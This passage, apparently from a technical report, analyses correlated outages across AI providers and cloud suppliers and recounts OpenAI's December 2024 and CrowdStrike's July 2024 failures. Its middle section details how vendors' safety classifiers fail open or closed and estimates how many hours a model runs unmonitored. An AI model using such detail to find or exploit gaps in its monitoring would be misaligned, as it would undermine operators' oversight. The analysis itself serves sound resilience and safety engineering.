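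Chu and colleagues link both Claude and Character.AI to Google Cloud, yet the two services had no outage days in common during the 318 days covered by both records. This is weak evidence that a shared cloud is harmless, since independent services with the same outage rates would have had about a 12% chance of sharing none. On 12 June 2025, nine months after the data ended, a Google Cloud failure disrupted Claude, and Character.AI reportedly had problems too. The 318 days probably did not include a Google failure large enough to affect both.

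### Failures within one company

Services from the same company fail together far more often than services from different companies. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API shared 31 outage days, nearly seven times the number expected by chance. Claude had an outage on 24 of the 25 days when Anthropic's API did. A business that plans to switch from Claude's website to Anthropic's API during an outage would therefore gain little protection.

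Based on data from Chu and colleagues, an estimated 54% of Anthropic's incidents (56 of 104) affected all three of its services, while about 3% of OpenAI's (9 of 335) affected all four. The paper reports higher shares, 71.79% and 8.20%, but it appears to count an incident once for every service affected. Its chart shows 168 Anthropic incidents that affected all three services, although Anthropic had published only 141 incident reports in total. The lower estimates come from dividing each count in the chart by the number of services involved.

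The corrected figures still show a large difference between the companies. Chu and colleagues attribute it to poor isolation at Anthropic, but the products also differ. OpenAI's four services included DALL·E, which used its own model to make images. Anthropic's three all gave access to the same Claude models, so a fault in those models would affect all three.

*FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to January 2025 and added the image-generation company Stability.AI. Anthropic's failures still most often hit all three of its services, while those at OpenAI and Stability.AI mostly hit only one. The analysis compares services within each company, so it doesn't show whether rival companies' services fail together.

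### How companies count downtime

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports the availability figures that the companies' status pages showed in early September 2026. The table lists them beside averages from Chu and colleagues.

| Service | Average to August 2024 | 90 days to 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 99.64% |
| OpenAI's API | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| Claude's website | 99.84% | 99.4% |
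| Anthropic's API | 99.92% | 99.5% |

ChatGPT's downtime hardly changed, while Claude's almost quadrupled. Anthropic's API had been even less reliable in the spring, with uptime of about 99.05%, according to Uptime Institute.

The older figures show higher availability than a plain count of outage minutes would. Chu and colleagues followed a method that OpenAI uses and counted each minute of a partial outage, which affects a relatively small share of users, as 0.3 minutes. This reduced ChatGPT's outage time from 5,185 minutes to 2,744 and raised its availability from 99.36% to 99.66%. All 25 outages on Anthropic's API were partial, so the method removed 70% of its downtime. The companies may have calculated the 2026 figures differently, so small differences between the columns mean little.

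If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently at their 2026 rates, both would be down at the same time for about 11 minutes a year. A broader definition of an outage gives a very different figure. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, used status pages, archived copies, news and forums to compile a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, for a total of 838 hours. OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours.

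Each company therefore had some disruption a little over 5% of the time. At those rates, independent failures would overlap for about 25 hours a year, more than 100 times the estimate from the status pages.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two methods count small faults. The registry appears to count a disruption at full length even if it affects only one model. Companies also keep an incident open while they check that a fix works. Chu and colleagues found that this checking took up 68% of the time ChatGPT's incidents stayed open and 55% for Claude's. The 11-minute figure is the better guide for a business that can use any of a provider's models, and the 25-hour figure is closer for one that needs every feature.

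Wu's study of automated trading does not report how often AI companies fail together. It gives 2,586.5 hours of disruption across 17 model makers and 2,215 hours after merging overlaps, but the second figure covers a shorter period, so the difference between them is not joint downtime. Wu has published the registry, so a researcher could calculate the overlap between any two companies.

### User reports

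Ookla's study of reports to Downdetector is newer than the study by Chu and colleagues and does not depend on what companies choose to publish. According to IEEE ComSoc, it covers 3.7 million reports from US users over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a day as high-disruption for a service if the service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

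ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

Claude's reliability fell, but the threshold probably exaggerates the decline. When a service gains users quickly, complaints rise too, but its median still reflects the earlier, quieter months. In March 2026 Claude received an average of 2,830 reports a day. If its median for the whole study was below 283, an average day that March would have counted as highly disrupted. ChatGPT already had a large audience in early 2025, so its reports were less likely to grow many times over.

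The published results do not show how many of the 51 high-disruption days two services shared. Frequent failures often coincide by chance, and Claude had a high-disruption day on 39 of the quarter's 90 days. If the other three services had failed independently of Claude, about 5 of their 12 high-disruption days would still have fallen on one of Claude's.

The same study counted nearly 96,000 reports for Azure's outage in October 2025, compared with the 315,000 for the AWS outage nine days earlier. These totals show that a cloud failure can affect many people, but not how many were trying to use an AI service.

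The number of reports also depends on how many people use a service, so ranking outages by reports can understate those at services with fewer users. On 3 September 2026, reports in the United States peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, according to Notebookcheck. ChatGPT's routing error lasted 34 minutes, while Claude's errors lasted almost three hours.

### Microsoft's internal records

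Microsoft's engineers can see faults that never appear on a status page or on Downdetector. Ranganathan and colleagues found that 150 of 156 serious incidents there hit a single endpoint, but we can infer little from this about rare, wide outages. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and the sample contains only levels 2 and 2.5. An outage that stopped many endpoints at once might well rate 0 or 1. The sample also covers only three months. If wide outages happened once a year on average, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none in that time.

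Counting incidents also gives a small fault the same weight as a large one. Suppose the platform had 100 endpoints and each of the six wider incidents hit all of them. Those six would cause 600 endpoint failures, compared with 150 from all the others, so 4% of incidents would cause 80% of the failures. The study does not report how many endpoints the six incidents hit.

Ranganathan and colleagues' category of infrastructure failures includes individual broken machines and badly configured deployment templates, many of which would affect only one model. The study's 20% figure for this category therefore doesn't measure shared causes either, and it isn't an estimate of the beta factor.

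An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the severe incidents it analysed in depth, configuration problems 24.5%, and code bugs 21.5%. The two studies sort causes differently, so the difference between 27% and 20% is not evidence of improvement. The paper omits the number of incidents because of company policy, so it shows which causes were common but not how often services failed.

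Internal records have gaps too. Engineers or customers, rather than automatic monitors, discovered 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Some short faults that monitors miss probably end before anyone records them. Availability figures may also leave out the 14.5% of severe incidents in which the service kept responding but its output was wrong or unsuitable.

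### How the records disagree

Cloud providers and their users often notice different failures. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (Cetin, 2023) compared the failures each group reported for the largest clouds between 2018 and 2020.

| Cloud | Failures the company reported | Failures found in user reports |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 442 | 42 |
| AWS | 380 | 452 |
| Azure | 211 | 314 |

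Google Cloud reported more failures than its rivals did, but users reported the fewest for Google. Only 12 failures matched by starting time across the two sets of reports. Neither Google's smaller number of customers nor the fact that its user data begin ten months later is likely to explain a tenfold gap. Cetin notes that one person can report the same failure twice, that some reports come from people whose own equipment is at fault, and that users may stop reporting before a long outage ends.

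User reports and providers' own records agree better on large failures. In *Cloud Uptime Archive* by Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025), user reports matched four of the five major failures acknowledged by GitHub, the software-hosting company, and two of the four acknowledged by AWS. Many minor failures had no match. A count of joint outages is therefore more trustworthy if it includes only large ones that appear in both kinds of record, though it will miss smaller ones.

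User complaints and the provider's own reports can also start at different times. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT rose about 26 minutes before OpenAI reported that it was investigating. On 13 July 2020, GitHub began investigating a failure at 4:06 UTC, before most of its users had started work, and their complaints came later in the morning. These delays matter when an analyst tries to establish which of two services failed first, as on 3 September 2026.

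Mistaken reports can make a service appear to have failed alongside others when it did not. Downdetector received around 500 reports about Gemini on 3 September, although Google posted no outage notice. *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, nevertheless listed Gemini among the failed services and stated that the companies had confirmed the disruptions. A researcher who relied on that entry would count four failed services instead of three.

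Automatic tests can miss failures. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some companies' APIs return an error message with the code that normally means success. A monitor that checks only the code would record the service as working.

Outages can also appear in data that neither AI companies nor complaints sites control. Wu reports that the number of accounts releasing new trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, fell by about a third on the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic. Programs already in use kept trading. The drop supports the status pages' record of disruptions and suggests that many developers did not switch to a rival AI service.

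Every public record is weakest on causes. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, companies blamed an outside cloud for 27%, the largest share. But 95% of their status reports give no cause. If that 95% also holds for the 709 disruptions at model makers, the 27% represents about ten cases. The 27% may also be too high, since companies may find it easier to name a supplier's fault than their own. Notebookcheck reports that Anthropic blamed a cloud provider for a fault on 28 August 2026 but named no supplier for the outage six days later.

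### A rough count for 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, three shared faults described in earlier sections probably disrupted services from more than one major AI company: Google Cloud's in June 2025, Cloudflare's in November 2025 and the one in Memphis in September 2026. That is about 1.6 a year, but with so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from one every three years to almost five a year. The count leaves out shared faults too small to make the news, and the evidence for Memphis is incomplete.

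A single shared fault can cause more joint downtime than many years of coincidental failures. The main part of the Cloudflare outage lasted about three hours and affected ChatGPT and, reportedly, Claude. If the two services failed independently at the rates on their 2026 status pages, they would take about 16 years to accumulate that much joint downtime.

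## What happens to safety monitoring in an outage

An AI service can lose its safety monitoring and still answer requests. Users would probably not notice, so the lapse might never appear on a status page or in complaints to Downdetector. Whether a service runs unmonitored in an outage depends on what the monitoring needs to run, and on whether engineers have set the service to keep answering without it (fail open) or to stop (fail closed).

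### Four kinds of monitoring

Some checks run before the service releases an answer. A *classifier*, usually a smaller AI model, reads the prompt, the answer or both and can block them. For an AI agent, a similar check reviews an action, such as editing a file, before the agent takes it. People or programs also search stored logs later for signs of misuse. Operators track errors and delays to monitor the health of their machines, and companies report incidents to customers, regulators and the public.

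| Monitoring | What it needs | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before release | A working classifier, a network path to it and enough time | The service releases unchecked answers | The service refuses requests |
| Later review of logs | Log storage, and reviewers who can reach it | The service answers without keeping a record | The service stops until it can write logs again |
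| Health monitoring | Measurements from the machines, alerts, and staff who can log in | Requests keep going to machines in unknown condition | Software removes or restarts those machines |
| Outside reporting | Facts about the incident and a working channel | The status page still shows normal service | The status page shows "unknown" |

If the logs survive, an interruption only delays log review. For example, if reviewers stop for four hours and then work 20% faster than new logs arrive, they catch up 20 hours after resuming. But if log storage fails while the service keeps answering, nobody can review those answers later.

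Health monitoring that fails closed can make an outage worse, as it did in October 2025 when AWS's load balancers removed working machines. Failing open also has drawbacks. In most of the serious incidents at Microsoft that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, users received a general server error. The researchers took this as a sign of gaps in monitoring that let requests reach engines that could not serve them. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of the 156 incidents. Some faults went unnoticed for longer because an endpoint had little traffic, an alert was misconfigured or a measurement was missing.

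External reporting does not control any requests, so an interruption mainly delays news of a problem. For example, Google's authorisation failure in June 2025 took down its status page.

A check can also keep running but return wrong results, as Cloudflare's bot scoring did in November 2025. Setting the software to fail open or fail closed doesn't help in that case, because the software receives what looks like a valid result.

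### What suppliers publish about unreachable filters

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it. The reply has a success code but includes an error object indicating that the contents were not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. The check allows an application to fail closed by discarding the answer, and developers who omit it may unknowingly pass unfiltered text to users.

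Those answers may be hard to filter afterwards, because Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for filtering. The developer would need its own logs. Microsoft separately monitors the service for abuse, but the overview does not explain what happens to requests if that monitoring stops.

Model Armor, Google's filter for its Gemini models on Google Cloud, also fails open. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and continues if the filter is not available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. If a failover moved requests to a region without Model Armor, Gemini would therefore answer them unscreened. If the new region has the filter but lacks the customer's template of rules, the requests fail instead.

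OpenAI offers developers a library called Guardrails, which adds checks to their applications. By default, if a check cannot run, the library returns the value for "no violation" and the application continues. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". The name is confusing because safety engineers normally call a system fail-safe if it stops in a harmless state when it breaks. Developers can choose a strict mode that raises an error instead.

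Cloudflare's AI Gateway can check prompts and answers with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that runs on Cloudflare's own Workers AI platform. Customers can set each type of harmful content to "block" or "flag". According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if Workers AI does not respond, the gateway refuses requests when any category is set to "block", but lets them proceed without evaluation when categories are only set to "flag".

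Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fails closed in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. According to Anthropic, auto mode does not approve an action if the classifier cannot produce a verdict. The agent can try again or continue with tasks that only read data. When Anthropic's servers do the checking, auto mode stops the agent's turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict. Users can also leave auto mode and approve actions themselves.

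This caution means that minor faults can stop useful work. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check. Claude Code now refreshes the token and tries again. Such faults matter more as auto mode spreads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for four plans, and an October update extended auto mode to new sessions in most Claude apps on three of those plans.

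When Amazon's filter fails, the software that calls it determines whether requests are blocked or let through. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* lists an error that the service returns when it is unavailable. A gateway from MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, rejects the request by default if Amazon's filter fails or takes longer than five seconds, but customers can set it to let requests through instead. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a similar default for another company's filter.

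TrueFoundry, which also makes an AI gateway, lets customers choose whether to allow or refuse requests when the filter fails. It suggests that customers first only record what the filter would catch, then enforce its decisions but allow requests when it fails. It recommends refusing requests during a failure only to customers who need strict compliance.

These choices may reflect the likely harm in each case. A chatbot's filter would have passed most requests anyway, so refusing all of them during a filter outage mainly affects harmless users. An agent can mistakenly delete files or send messages, which may be impossible to undo. Claude Code's rule for missing verdicts fits that reasoning, though a chatbot that answers questions about weapons or suicide can also do irreversible harm.

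All these rules apply to developers' tools or to a coding agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to publish equivalent rules for the filters in ChatGPT, the Gemini app and ordinary Claude conversations, or to publish what their services do when those services cannot write the logs that reviewers need.

### Hours without a monitor

The most important case is a model that keeps running while its monitor is down. If the service fails open, the time it spends in this state is:

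Unmonitored time = monitor's downtime × (1 − share of that downtime when the model is also down)

Suppose the model and the monitor are each down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the model is also down for 1% of the monitor's downtime, so it runs unmonitored for about 87 hours a year. If half the monitor's failures also stop the model, and all failures last equally long, the figure falls to about 44 hours.

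A service that fails closed never runs unmonitored, but it is down whenever the model or the monitor is down. The table compares the two choices.

| Share of monitor's downtime when the model is also down | Fails open: unmonitored hours a year | Fails closed: hours a year without service |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 87 | 174 |
| 10% | 79 | 166 |
| 50% | 44 | 131 |
| 90% | 9 | 96 |
| 100% | 0 | 88 |

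If a model and its safety classifier run in the same building, a power cut there stops both at once, so no unchecked answers reach users. Sharing infrastructure helps in this case, but it makes a backup provider less useful, because a backup has to work when the first provider does not.

The benefit of a model and its safety classifier failing together depends on their also recovering together. After the AWS outage of October 2025, some services took hours longer to return than others. If a model came back at noon and its classifier at two o'clock, a service that fails open would run unmonitored for two hours.

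The length of an outage is only a rough measure of its harm. A service that answers a million requests an hour would release about 87 million unchecked answers in 87 hours. If its safety classifier normally blocks one answer in 10,000, about 8,700 of those would have been blocked. The model would still refuse many harmful requests because of its training. Classifiers are probably more likely to fail or run late when traffic is heavy, so the share of answers that go unchecked could be higher than the share of hours the classifier is down.

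If a second monitor failed independently of the first, it would cut the unmonitored time from 87 hours to about 52 minutes a year. If 10% of each monitor's failures also took down the other (a beta factor of 10%), the unmonitored time would be about 9.4 hours. A second monitor therefore helps less when it shares infrastructure with the first, although it does help for a monitor to share infrastructure with the model.

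A shared filter can make otherwise independent AI providers unavailable at the same time. A business with two independent providers, each down 1% of the time, has neither for about 53 minutes a year. If it sends all its requests through one filter that is also down 1% of the time and fails closed (blocks requests when it is down), it has no usable provider for about 88 hours a year. The filter is a minimal cut set by itself, since its failure alone cuts off both providers.

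When a shared fault stops both the model and its monitoring, the model runs unmonitored for only a short time. The outage can still be long, because engineers may lose the measurements and access they need to repair the fault.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how new monitoring software took down ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Sora on 11 December 2024. The company ran its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns programs to machines. Each cluster had a control plane, which engineers and programs reached through its API servers, and a data plane, which ran the models.

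Engineers wanted to see the state of the control planes in more detail, so they deployed a *telemetry* service, which collects measurements from machines. Its settings made every machine in a cluster perform demanding operations on the API servers, and the work each operation required grew with the size of the cluster. If that work grew in proportion to cluster size, the total load grew with the square of the number of machines, so a cluster ten times as large would have had a hundred times the load.

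The engineers had tried the telemetry service a day earlier in a test cluster, where it caused no problems, probably because the cluster was too small. They had also checked its use of memory and processing power in all clusters, but not the load it would put on the API servers. That load overwhelmed the servers in most of the large clusters, and the control planes failed.

The models could mostly run without a control plane, but OpenAI's services used DNS to find each other, and DNS depended on the control plane. At first, copies of recent DNS records stored on each machine kept the services working, which hid the fault while the rollout continued. As the copies expired over the next 20 minutes, services lost contact with each other, and their new lookups added to the load on the control plane.

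| Pacific time | Event on 11 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| 14:23 | Automatic deployment of the telemetry service starts |
| 14:51 | The change begins to reach clusters |
| 15:13 | Alerts notify engineers |
| 15:16 | Engineers identify the cause, and customers see the first minor effects |
| 15:20 | The change has reached every cluster |
| 15:27 | Engineers start moving traffic away from affected clusters |
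| 15:40 | The effect on customers peaks |
| 16:36 | The first cluster recovers |
| 17:36 | The API has largely recovered |
| 17:45 | ChatGPT has largely recovered |
| 19:01 | ChatGPT and Sora are fully back |
| 19:38 | All clusters and all models in the API are back |

The existing alerts worked, and engineers knew the cause within three minutes. They needed another 80 minutes to recover the first cluster. To remove the telemetry service, they had to use the API servers it was overloading, so the overload blocked the repair.

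To regain access, engineers simultaneously shrank clusters to reduce the number of requests, blocked network access to the API servers' administrative functions, and gave those servers more capacity. Together these measures let them remove the telemetry service. Meanwhile, they sent traffic to healthy clusters where they could. Some clusters took longer to recover because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time, and engineers had to intervene by hand.

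The outage combined a common-mode failure with a cascade. One faulty configuration reached every cluster, and inside the large clusters the failure spread from the control plane to DNS and then to the services.

OpenAI planned five fixes:

1. Release infrastructure changes in phases, and monitor the health of the clusters as well as the services running on them.
2. Test what happens when the data plane loses its control plane, and deliberately release bad changes to see whether the company's systems detect and reverse them.
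3. Build emergency access to the API servers that works under any conditions.
4. Separate the data plane from the control plane, so that important services can keep running without it.
5. Speed up recovery with better caching and limits on the demand from restarting services, and practise replacing a whole cluster quickly.

Phased releases would help only if each phase lasted long enough for failures to appear. Cached DNS records took up to 20 minutes to expire, so a cluster could look healthy for most of that time after its control plane had failed. Emergency access would have addressed the long delay more directly, because engineers already knew what to remove. Separating the control and data planes is probably the most valuable fix for users, since ChatGPT could then have kept working during the repair.

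The account does not show whether OpenAI finished all five. The faulty configuration update of July 2026 again stopped several products at once, but the promised rules for infrastructure changes may not have covered that update.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, five months before OpenAI's outage, the security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure by sending a faulty update to Falcon, its program that monitors computers for attacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were still severe because many essential businesses used Falcon. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that the update halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government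 agencies.

Part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. From there it can detect and stop malicious programs that an ordinary application might miss, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike tested new versions of Falcon extensively. It also sent out frequent data files with new patterns to look for, so it could respond to attacks without changing the program.

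CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern, introduced that February, whose definition listed 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every pattern accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. The automated tests also accepted any value for that input, so they missed the mistake. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

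A separate validation program had approved the new pattern because both relied on the same wrong definition, which specified 21 inputs. Programs written from one faulty specification can share its mistake in the same way. CrowdStrike had not set up a staged release for these files, which would have limited the initial damage to a small group of machines.

Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. A company with servers on two operating systems therefore had some protection, even if it ran Falcon on both, but two backup servers that both ran Windows and Falcon had none.

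The repair was slow because a crashed computer cannot easily receive a corrected file. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, CrowdStrike's fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a limited version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Ten days later, the number of online Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99% of normal.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also started releasing pattern files in stages, checking the effects before each expansion, and gave customers more control over when they receive updates. Slower updates mean that some machines wait longer for protection against a new attack.

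In the CrowdStrike outage, as at OpenAI, software meant to protect a system had enough access to stop it. CrowdStrike's failure also spread across companies, because thousands of businesses had installed the same product. A safety filter used by many AI services could cause a similar failure, especially if it failed closed (blocked all requests when it broke) and its supplier updated every copy at once. Those services would stop answering without their machines crashing.

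### Independence of protective systems

Safety engineers have a rule that protection should be independent of what it protects. A pressure relief valve should not rely on the controller that regulates the pressure, because one fault in the controller could then cause dangerous pressure and disable the valve. US regulations require a nuclear reactor's protection system to be separate enough from its control system to keep working if the control system fails. If the protection system loses power or is disconnected, it must fail into a safe state or one that the designers have shown to be acceptable.

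Many reactors meet the second requirement with electromagnets that hold control rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which drop and stop the nuclear reaction. Losing power therefore triggers the shutdown instead of preventing it.

Some shared infrastructure is acceptable for AI monitoring. A classifier can safely share a power supply with the model it monitors if a power cut stops both. Relying on something the model does not need, such as a separate login service or a database of rules, is more dangerous. If that fails, the model keeps running without a check unless the AI service fails closed, meaning it blocks requests when the classifier is unavailable.

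Claude Code's classifier normally runs on the same API or cloud provider as the model it supervises, so if the whole provider fails, the agent and the classifier both stop. But Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so the classifier's model can be overloaded while the main one still works. In that case, safety depends on failing closed, which means blocking the actions that the classifier would normally check.

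Moving a classifier to a different cloud from the model makes their failures more independent, but it can increase the time the model runs unmonitored. In the earlier example, the model runs unmonitored for 44 hours a year if half of the monitor's failures also stop the model, and for 87 hours if the two fail independently. A company that moves its classifier therefore has more reason to make the service fail closed or to add a second classifier.

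Engineers need logs and health monitoring most when the model is down. If these run on the same cluster as the model, an outage can keep engineers from seeing what caused it. Their storage, alerts and access should be separate from the model's. OpenAI's alerts met this standard during its December 2024 outage, but its repair tools did not.

The service must also be independent of its monitoring, so that a monitoring fault cannot stop the service by accident. Faults in OpenAI's telemetry service and CrowdStrike's update both caused such accidental outages. A filter that fails closed does not violate this requirement when it refuses requests it cannot check, because its designers chose to give up availability in that case.

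### Public evidence of lapses

The public accounts of the major outages from 2024 to 2026 described here do not establish that a shared outage caused AI safety monitoring to lapse. OpenAI does not mention safety filters in its account of the 11 December outage. The filters may have failed with the models or kept working, and some may have returned later than the models they checked.

Cloudflare's outage of 12 June 2025 is the closest known case, but its effect on safety monitoring is inferred. Workers AI, the platform that now runs Cloudflare's filter, failed completely that day. If the filter had the same design and rules then, customers who had set it to block harmful content would have lost service. For customers who had set it only to flag such content, any request that got through AI Gateway would have reached a model without being evaluated. There may have been few such requests, because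 AI Gateway was failing too.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that lapses are rare, because a filter that fails open, letting answers through unchecked, leaves almost no trace outside the company. Users can report the refusals that result when a filter fails closed and blocks answers instead. Unusually, Azure OpenAI attaches an error object to each unfiltered answer, so a customer that saved those objects could count its unchecked answers during an outage and compare the total with that of a normal day.

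## Designing AI systems that do not fail together

Customers can protect themselves against shared faults by adding suppliers or by keeping a way to work without AI. Suppliers can limit how far a fault spreads inside their own systems, but no remedy addresses every shared fault.

| Remedy | Fault it guards against | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model provider | A fault inside one AI company | Testing and maintaining prompts for two models | Both providers use the same CDN, cloud or building |
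| Second cloud or CDN | Failure of one supplier | Duplicate data, settings and security rules | One supplier depends on the other |
| Isolated cells | An overload or bad update in one cell | Spare capacity in every cell | All cells receive the same bad data |
| Gradual release | Faulty software or settings | Slower changes, including security fixes | The fault appears after the release ends |
| Last good configuration | Unreadable new settings | Settings that are out of date | The saved copy contains the fault |
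| Retry limits | Overload after a short fault | Lost requests that another attempt might have saved | Other customers keep retrying |
| Reserved capacity | Overload by a rival's users | Chips that mostly sit idle | The reserved chips are at the failed site |
| Reduced service without AI | Any AI outage | Staff and training | Too few people for the work |

### Second suppliers

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, so a backup provider can cost little while it is not in use. But to keep it ready, engineers have to adapt prompts to the second model, check its answers, and repeat both steps whenever either company changes its model.

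An ordinary contract with a second provider may not guarantee capacity during the main provider's outage, when many other customers switch too. Reserving capacity helps but is expensive. If the main provider is down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year, a business would pay for 100 hours of reserved capacity for every hour it used. It could instead send part of its normal traffic to the second provider all year, which would also show that the connection works.

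The software that switches between providers is a new shared component. If this gateway is down 0.1% of the time, its customer loses access to both providers for 8.8 hours a year. The shared faults in the earlier example cause the same amount of downtime when the beta factor is 10%.

An AI company with a second CDN could have moved its traffic during Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 if it could change its DNS records without Cloudflare's dashboard. It would also have needed up-to-date firewall rules and bot checks at both CDNs, or attackers could have exploited the weaker one. A second cloud is harder to maintain because the data in both clouds must match. Cloudflare had trouble keeping data matched in Workers KV, and stopped using its second storage supplier a few months before the remaining one failed.

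### What a new model loses

A backup model may answer promptly and still do worse than the model it replaces, because it has to continue a conversation or task that another model began.

Pandey and Singh designed *ContinuityBench* to test whether a backup model can continue a conversation when the first model fails. It uses 150 artificial conversations, each of which starts with a fact, such as the user's favourite cuisine, moves on to unrelated subjects, and ends with a question about the fact. The test simulates a failure before that last question, so the question goes to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Claude almost always recalled the fact when it received the whole conversation, and never when it received only the question. Sending the history added 59 milliseconds on average, though response times varied by several seconds for other reasons.

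The score of zero is weak evidence of how real gateways perform. Pandey and Singh deliberately deleted the conversation history in that version and called that version the industry standard, but they also write that LiteLLM forwards the identical request to the backup. A chat request normally includes the whole conversation, so LiteLLM's customers would probably keep the history. The test also left out voice calls, answers cut off halfway and repeated failures.

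An early version of their software had a more worrying fault. The software stored conversation histories together, so the backup received fragments of other conversations, yet every request returned a success code. The success rate was almost perfect with five conversations at once but fell to about 28% with 100. At a bank, such a bug could reveal one customer's details to another.

*Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh's catalogue of gateway failures, includes this bug and four others. They found two in their own tests, including the retry storm described earlier, and three in LiteLLM's public bug reports. In one LiteLLM bug, the gateway counted requests in progress but did not always subtract those that ended in an error. The count eventually reached its limit, and the gateway rejected all of a customer's requests even when none were running. Another merged instructions for separate tools into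 unreadable text, which caused an error only on the next turn. In the third, a routine health check briefly froze the whole gateway each time it ran.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, where the gateway reports success while damaging the conversation. Only two of their five cases fit this description, too few to establish a general pattern. But a monitor that checks only error codes would miss both, so customers should also test the content of the backup's answers.

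The earlier model's style can affect the backup too. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) paired nine models from several companies in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. One model handled each conversation until the last turn, and another finished it. The researchers compared the result with the second model's score when it handled the whole conversation alone.

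Switching models changed scores on a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns. The largest loss was about 8 percentage points (GPT-5 nano to Claude Haiku 4.5), and the largest gain was 13 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 nano). Of 72 possible switches, 18 had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance. Some weaker models probably benefited from having a good example to follow. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the method is now more useful than the individual scores. Khraishi and colleagues at the bank NatWest recommend replaying old conversations through a planned backup before relying on it, and watching its first answers after a real switch.

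Switching to another system can lose more work for an AI agent than for a chatbot, since the agent may have been working on a task for an hour. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) uses that term for the extra work a new agent does when it receives too little information, such as inspecting the same files again.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 58,000 times on 500 real software problems. Most runs switched between a strong model and a cheaper, weaker one from the same company. The model taking over always received the edited files, but only sometimes the record of earlier work. The table shows how much of the strong model's advantage over the weak one remained after the switch.

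| Switch | Record of earlier work | Claude models | GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong to weak | Complete | 50% | 79% |
| Strong to weak | None | 28% | 53% |
| Weak to strong | Complete | 47% | 36% |
| Weak to strong | None | 64% | 84% |

An outage can require switching to a weaker backup model when the main model fails, then switching back when it recovers. The results suggest giving the backup the complete record but giving the returning main model only the files. With the Claude models, discarding the weaker model's work and starting again solved more problems than passing on the complete record, and cost $0.90 a task instead of $1.61.

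A summary written by the outgoing strong model worked about as well as the complete record. A model cannot write a summary once it is down, so the application would have to save summaries as it ran. Ganz and colleagues studied switches meant to save money, not outages, and ran each task only once in each setup. Switching to another company's model may lose more, because models from different companies differ more.

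### Containing a fault

Suppliers can divide a service into *cells*, independent copies that each serve some of the customers. With ten equal cells, an overload confined to one affects a tenth of customers. AWS uses availability zones similarly, to make it less likely that one infrastructure failure affects most of a service's machines. Cells do not protect against bad data sent to all of them. In June 2025, Google had a separate copy of Service Control in every region, but a single policy change crashed them all.

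Gradual release limits the damage from a faulty change. Suppose a company sends each change to 1% of its servers, then to 10%, 50% and finally all of them, waiting 20 minutes between steps. A fault that appears after 10 minutes has reached 1% of the servers, and one that appears after 45 minutes has reached half. With longer waits, the company can catch more faults before full release, but urgent protection against attacks is delayed.

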